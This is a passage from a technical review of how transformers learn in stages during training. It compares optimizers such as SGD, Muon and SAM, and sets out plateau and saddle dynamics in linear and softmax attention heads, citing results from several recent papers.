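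One of these tasks uses sequences that move around a cycle of N numbers in steps of a fixed size, the skip. With N = 8, a sequence with skip 2 might run 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and one with skip −2 might run 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. A transformer with two layers and two softmax heads per layer was trained to predict the next number. It was trained on skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on skip −2, so training included the reversals of skips 1 and 3 but not of skip 2.

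A model trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) predicted the held-out skip −2 nearly as well as skip 2, but a model trained with Muon predicted it poorly. The SGD model's weights had effectively low rank, and it relied more on one head, while the Muon model used both heads more equally. The contrast persisted with skip −1 held out instead, or with three or four heads per layer.

The experiment shows that the optimizer can determine whether a model generalizes, but SGD's advantage disappeared as the model came closer to a practical transformer. SGD also failed on the unseen skip when cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, replaced squared error, and when the model included layer normalization or the feed-forward layers that standard transformers contain. Lower-rank heads hurt SGD's performance too.

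The evidence that the one-by-one order caused the advantage is also mixed. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that Muon spreads related skips over different heads, but Muon also failed with a single head per layer, and introducing the skips gradually did not help it. The best support comes from AdamW, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. AdamW failed on the unseen skip in ordinary training, but did better when the researchers switched on the heads, and the rows of each key and query matrix, one at a time. Success varied greatly with the learning rate.

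SGD and spectral gradient descent also differed on a linear network in which seven input sources and seven output sources shared a hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output combinations. SGD found a rank-four solution that worked for all 49, while spectral gradient descent memorized the 14 it had seen. It did so even though each batch held only 14 examples, so small batches do not always restore the benefits of sequential learning.

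All these models are small enough to train in minutes on one GPU. Dragutinović and colleagues say their work does not show how Muon behaves at larger scale. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so SGD is not a ready alternative.

### When the strongest feature is misleading

Learning the strongest feature first is useful only if that feature generalizes beyond the training data. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by training a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. The pixel is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but not in ordinary images. They then measured how well the network recognized digits without the pixel.

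At low pixel brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it relied on the shape of the digit for longer. Muon overtook SGD as the pixel got brighter. The proposed explanation is that a bright pixel becomes the dominant feature, so SGD learns it first, while Muon learns the pixel and the shape together. The comparison uses the best accuracy during training, so it assumes you know when to stop training.

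Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, found that Muon helped when the misleading feature was strong from the outset. That feature was color, and each digit in their images had its usual color 99 percent of the time. Muon did better than the other optimizers on digits in the wrong color, especially early in training. It also did better on rare classes in two image datasets where common classes had 20 times as many examples. For a linear model with unequal class sizes, they prove that gradient descent and the spectral method approach the same solution, but the spectral method has a lower error on the rarest class if training stops early.

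### Sharpness-aware minimization

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* also argues for more even learning, using the attention layer with separate rank-one keys and queries. It compares gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to find regions where the loss is flat. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

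For a small growing head with v = ‖k‖ = ‖q‖, uphill means toward zero. Each of the three sizes shrinks by ρ/√3 before SAM computes the gradient, which lowers the growth rate. To first order in ρ, the paper's theorem gives

```
gradient descent:   τ dv/dt = λ² v²
SAM:                τ dv/dt = λ² v² − (2ρ/√3) λ² v
```

SAM therefore slows the learning of every eigenvector, although the paper's introduction describes it as speeding up the harder ones. The slowdown is proportionally greatest for the strongest eigenvector, whose head has the smallest final weights. According to a second theorem, the learning times are more even under SAM, as measured by their entropy after scaling them to sum to one. The theorem assumes that all heads start at the same size, that this size exceeds 2ρ/√3, and that the early phase ends at a fixed fraction of λ^(−1/3).

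The effect is small, and the theorem gives only its direction. Suppose the heads start at 0.01, 2ρ/√3 is 0.005, and the early phase ends at a tenth of λ^(−1/3). SAM then lengthens the wait by 42 percent for the eigenvalue 0.4 and by 40 percent for 0.1, so the ratio between the two waits falls only from 16.5 to 16.3. The ratio cannot fall below 16 in these equations, because both terms contain λ². SAM produced more even drops and a lower median test loss in the paper's 25 simulated runs, but this theorem can explain only a slight change in the spacing.

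### Changing the data instead of the optimizer

Training language models with SAM takes a lot of time and memory. In the paper's test, a variant of SAM took about six times as long as AdamW and used twice the memory. The paper's method therefore aims to make learning more even by changing the training data. In the linear model, raising the weakest eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the length of its plateau to a quarter.

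For language models, the method first trains a small model briefly and records its loss on every example at five points during training. It then sorts the examples into two clusters by their loss curves and duplicates the cluster with the higher loss. In MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions, this cluster held about 38 percent of the examples. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning.

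| Model | Optimizer | Original data | Hard examples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AdamW | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama3.2-1B | AdamW | 28.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemma3-1B | AdamW | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | AdamW | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Muon | 57.2 | 58.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 18 percent is Gemma3-1B's relative improvement, or 3.2 percentage points. The paper reports scores from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores in both columns slightly.

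Longer training does not explain the gains. Duplicating the same number of random examples left accuracy at 54.2 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 28.3 percent for Llama3.2-1B, and duplicating easy examples lowered it to 53.0 and 26.6 percent. But duplicating hard examples also gives them more weight in the loss, which could raise accuracy even if the order of learning had no effect. The gain was smaller under Muon, as expected if Muon already learns features more evenly, but the comparison covers only one model.

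## Do the stages survive with softmax attention?

Practical transformers use softmax attention, so the linear theory helps to explain them only if the stages it describes also occur with softmax. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding softmax to both of their attention layers and changing nothing else. With merged key and query, the loss again dropped once in all six runs. With separate rank-one keys and queries, it dropped several times, and training was much slower between drops.

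The paper gives no theory for the softmax runs. The fixed points, the plateau heights and the equation for a single growing head all come from the linear layer. The softmax runs therefore match the linear theory only in whether the loss falls in one drop or several. The loss curves alone do not show which eigenvectors the softmax heads learned, or in what order.

### What the softmax adds near zero

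A short calculation shows why the early dynamics might be similar. Leaving out the query's own column and the fixed scaling factor, a softmax head with value weight v and key-query matrix U computes

```
v Σₙ pₙ yₙ ,     pₙ = e^(sₙ) / Σₘ e^(sₘ) ,     sₙ = xₙᵀ U x_q
```

When the scores sₙ are small, this is approximately

```
v ȳ + v (β − ȳ x̄)ᵀ U x_q
```

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels in the prompt. The second term is the output of a linear head, except that it subtracts the average input from each input. The first term is new. It appears because softmax weights always sum to one, so a head with no preference among the tokens still returns the average label. That average is unrelated to the query's label, so it only adds error.

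For rank-one heads, the flow equation for the value weights near zero becomes

```
τ dvᵢ/dt ≈ kᵢᵀ Λ² qᵢ − (tr(Λ)/N) Σⱼ vⱼ
```

The key and query equations change only by a factor of 1 − 1/N. The origin is still a saddle, and Λ² still turns small keys and queries toward the leading eigenvector. But the new term pushes the sum of the value weights toward zero. With four heads, 31 pairs and tr(Λ) = 1, this sum shrinks by a factor of e in about 8τ, while the first plateau of the linear layer lasts 625τ.

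This pressure changes training after the first drop. When one head's value weight grows, the other heads' value weights have to move in the opposite direction to keep the sum near zero. In the linear layer, by contrast, an idle head's value weight, key and query are all small. The linear formula for later plateaus therefore can't carry over unchanged. Softmax also breaks part of the conservation law, because ‖k‖² − ‖q‖² stays constant but ‖k‖² − v² does not.

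### Positive and negative heads

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports this cancellation in trained softmax layers. The inputs had five dimensions of equal variance, each prompt contained 40 pairs, and the label noise had a variance of 0.1. The key and query matrices were full-size. In every head, the product of the key and query matrices became a multiple ω of the identity matrix, and ω had the same sign as the head's value weight. The value weights summed to roughly zero across heads.

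With two heads, the value weights ended near 3.50 and −3.50, and the coefficients ω near 0.127 and −0.127. The average label cancels between two heads with opposite signs, while their linear terms add. The combined coefficient is 2 × 3.50 × 0.127 = 0.89, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.88. With four heads, one became positive, two became negative, and the last shrank to almost nothing. The four-head layer made nearly the same predictions as the two-head layer.

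He et al. divide training into two stages. In the first, the value weights come to sum to zero, each head's two coefficients take the same sign, and the combined coefficient approaches its best value. In the second, the coefficients ω become equal in magnitude across the active heads and shrink, while the value weights grow to compensate.

These stages differ from the plateaus and drops of the linear theory because almost all the improvement comes in the early stage. By the paper's approximate formula, a two-head layer with the best value weights has a loss of 0.239 when ω is 0.45 and 0.221 when ω is 0.127, compared with 1.1 before training.

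The layer does not learn components one at a time either, because a single number ω controls all five directions. This is consistent with the linear theory, which predicts no long plateaus between components when the heads have full rank and no preferred order when the variances are equal.

In another experiment with correlated inputs, the two heads again had opposite signs. Their key-query matrices were close to multiples of the matrix that linear attention learns from noisy labels. He et al. compare that matrix only with the trained weights, so the experiment does not show whether the strongest eigenvector was learned first.

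They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions, including the linear function 1 + Cx, but kept the division by the sum. The positive and negative heads appeared again, which suggests that the division produces them, but the path the weights took during training depended on the function.

Softmax heads can also specialize in different tasks when trained on several regression tasks. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) studies a layer with as many heads as tasks and a special initialization. During a warm-up phase, the head that starts out best on a task gradually comes to dominate the others on it, and then the loss falls suddenly. This resembles the rich-get-richer process in linear attention, although here the value weights adapt much faster than the key-query weights.

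### Heads that start together and separate later

In other softmax models, all the heads learn the same thing before they specialize. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers with one attention layer to predict the next token. That token depended on the previous 12, which formed three groups of four positions. Each group influenced the prediction through its own matrix, and the matrices differed in strength.

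All three heads first attended to the most important group. One head then moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and eventually each head attended to a different group. The full model's predictions changed in the same order. They were closest first to those of a transformer that could attend to only four previous tokens, then to those of one that could attend to eight, and finally to those of one that could attend to all 12.

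Merging key and query did not remove these stages. This differs from linear attention, probably because of what a single head can represent. One merged linear head can solve the regression task, so no saddle exists between zero and the solution. In this task, one softmax head applies the same value matrix to every token it attends to, so it can't apply three different matrices to three groups. A layer with too few active heads can therefore be stuck at a partial solution whether the key and query weights are merged or separate.

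Yüksel and colleagues analyze a simplified regression version in which each group has one position and attention depends only on position. Identical heads converge to a saddle where every head attends to the top position and has the value matrix A₁/h, where A₁ is the strongest matrix and h is the number of heads. Heads that start slightly different follow this path for a limited time.

One head then diverges from the others. Its value matrix begins to learn the second matrix while its attention is still mostly on the first position, which adds an unwanted term to the prediction. The remaining heads cancel this term by learning its negative. Yüksel and colleagues found the same negative components in a transformer trained on the original task.

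The cause is therefore a saddle that the heads reach by competing for the same pattern. A separation of time scales also contributes, because attention that is already concentrated on one position changes slowly. The theorem on the second pattern assumes that the other heads adjust instantly and that the departing head has already begun to lower the loss. It doesn't prove that training from a random initialization leads to these conditions.

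In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Flammarion also links plateaus to near-fixed points in a simplified two-layer attention-only transformer. He says these points correspond to sub-n-grams, which are predictions from fewer preceding tokens than the task requires.

### Heads that learn mixtures of directions

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) found an order closer to the one in linear attention. Each sequence contains one token with a signal and several tokens of pure noise, and the layer has to return the token with the signal. The signal is a random combination of a few fixed directions. Each head has one trainable vector that scores the tokens, and the layer averages the heads' outputs without trainable value weights.

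If the signal has a nonzero average, all the heads quickly align with it. They then stay near a saddle before they separate and learn the remaining directions in order of decreasing variance. This is the variance of the signal's coefficients, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' task it is the variance of the input tokens.

This saddle arises because the signal, apart from its average, has no preferred sign, so the gradient along each remaining direction is zero until a head points slightly that way. It does not come from multiplying small weights, since each head trains only one vector. Fixing the value weights removes the saddle at zero in merged linear attention, but not this one.

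The heads also divide the directions differently. With two directions e₁ and e₂ and four softmax heads, the heads learn the four combinations ±e₁ ± e₂. With three directions and eight heads, they learn the eight combinations ±e₁ ± e₂ ± e₃. The layer still learns one direction after another, but no head specializes in a single direction. When Sagitova and colleagues normalized the attention weights jointly across all heads, each head did tend to learn one direction.

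The paper proves that high-dimensional training reduces to a small set of equations and derives the first escape when the average signal and the starting weights are small. For the later stages, it relies on numerical solutions and a heuristic argument about the shape of the loss.

### Repeated stages in a single head

*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports stages in a transformer with only one softmax attention head, so competition between heads can't explain them. The model also has trainable embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and an output matrix. The training sequences come from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one, and one token is much more frequent than the rest.

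Training goes through four stages:

1. The embeddings and the output matrix grow along a single direction set by the token frequencies. The key and query matrices stay small. The model approaches a saddle at which it predicts the overall token frequencies and ignores the current token.
2. The key and query matrices grow, and every token attends more to the most frequent one.
3. The embeddings of the frequent token and the other tokens move in opposite directions, which weakens this focus.
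4. Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open a new direction in the embeddings, and the cycle starts again.

The stages arise from a series of saddles and a separation of time scales, since the attention weights begin to grow only after the other weights have formed. In the analysis, when the rarer tokens are perfectly symmetric, the model is left at a point where the linearized equations have no escape direction. A difference of size δ in their frequencies creates one, with a growth rate proportional to δ.

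Chen and colleagues saw all four stages on synthetic data and similar shifts in attention on WikiText and TinyStories, two collections of English text. These experiments used the same simplified architecture. Chen and colleagues analyze one cycle and hypothesize that the remaining tokens repeat it, which the synthetic runs support.

### Gradual rank increase

Before the linear-attention result, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about stagewise learning in transformers that allows softmax and several layers, in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*. They assumed that the key, query, value and output matrices are diagonal, and trained only these attention weights. Each diagonal entry of the key-query product is then a product of two weights, as is each diagonal entry of the value-output product.

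If the weights start at a small scale α, each stage lasts a time proportional to log(1/α), and at most one entry becomes active per stage. Each stage therefore raises the rank of at most one product in one head, by one. The theorem also relies on assumptions about the training path, such as a unique next entry to activate, which were checked in experiments.

The diagonal assumption fixes the possible directions in advance, so no head has to learn an eigenvector. The theorem also gives little information about the regression task here, because no entry can become active within the time it covers. Near zero, the key-query entries have no effect because the value entries are tiny, and the value entries get no signal because the average label is unrelated to the query's label.

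Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained vision and language transformers without these restrictions. They subtracted the initial key-query product from the trained one and examined the singular values of the difference. The difference had low rank, and its rank grew during training, more visibly on the image dataset ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR-10. The trained matrices themselves need not have low rank, because they start from ordinary random weights, which do not. Gradually rising rank is consistent with sequential learning, but it can also occur without plateaus, so it is weaker evidence for saddles than the loss curves of Zhang and colleagues.

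Later work describes training in which rank falls rather than rising steadily. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyzes training from small initial weights, where the key and query matrices stay small while the other weights grow. When the key and query matrices become active, one direction dominates, and the rank of the matrices, rescaled to a fixed size, falls. This need not contradict the earlier result, which concerns the change from the initial weights. The effective rank of the full matrix can dip while the rank of the change rises, and Mainali and Teixeira measured such dips in softmax transformers.

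### Which features carry over

In several of the softmax models, heads still take on new roles in stages, and smaller starting weights still lead to longer plateaus. How much longer depends on the model. In the table, ε is the size of the starting weights unless the row gives another meaning.

| Model | How the wait depends on the start | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, merged | ln(1/ε) | Formula and simulations |
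| Linear attention, separate rank-one | 1/ε | Formula and simulations |
| Diagonal transformer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues | log(1/ε) per stage | Theorem with assumptions |
| Position-based attention, Yüksel and colleagues | Heads stay together for at least a time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the initial difference between them | Theorem for the simplified model |
| Single signal token, Sagitova and colleagues | log(√D/ε), where ε is the initial norm of a head's vector | Conjecture supported by simulations |
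| Markov data, Chen and colleagues | log(1/ε) | Linearized equations |

In the single-token model with D = 10,000, starting with weights one-tenth the size would make the wait about 1.5 times as long, compared with ten times as long in linear attention with separate rank-one weights. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting size only in linear layers, so how the wait scales with starting size in their softmax layer with separate weights is unknown. In Yüksel and colleagues' experiments, smaller starting attention weights slowed learning, and when those weights started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and learned only the first pattern.

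Learning the strongest structure first also recurs, including in the GPT-2 runs on mixed tasks, but "strongest" can mean the most important positions, the most variable signal direction or the most frequent token. Evidence that each successive head learns the next eigenvector of the token covariance comes only from linear attention.

The models also behave differently when strengths are equal. Linear attention can keep its plateaus when all eigenvalues are equal, but when Yüksel and colleagues made their three groups equally important, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two together. The single-token model learns directions of equal strength at the same time.

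The exact plateau heights also depend on the linear regression model, where learning eigenvector d lowers the loss by λ_d/κ_d. In Yüksel and colleagues' simplified model, learning a pattern lowers the loss by half the squared norm of its matrix. So exact heights are possible with softmax, but no one has derived them for the softmax layer that Zhang and colleagues trained.
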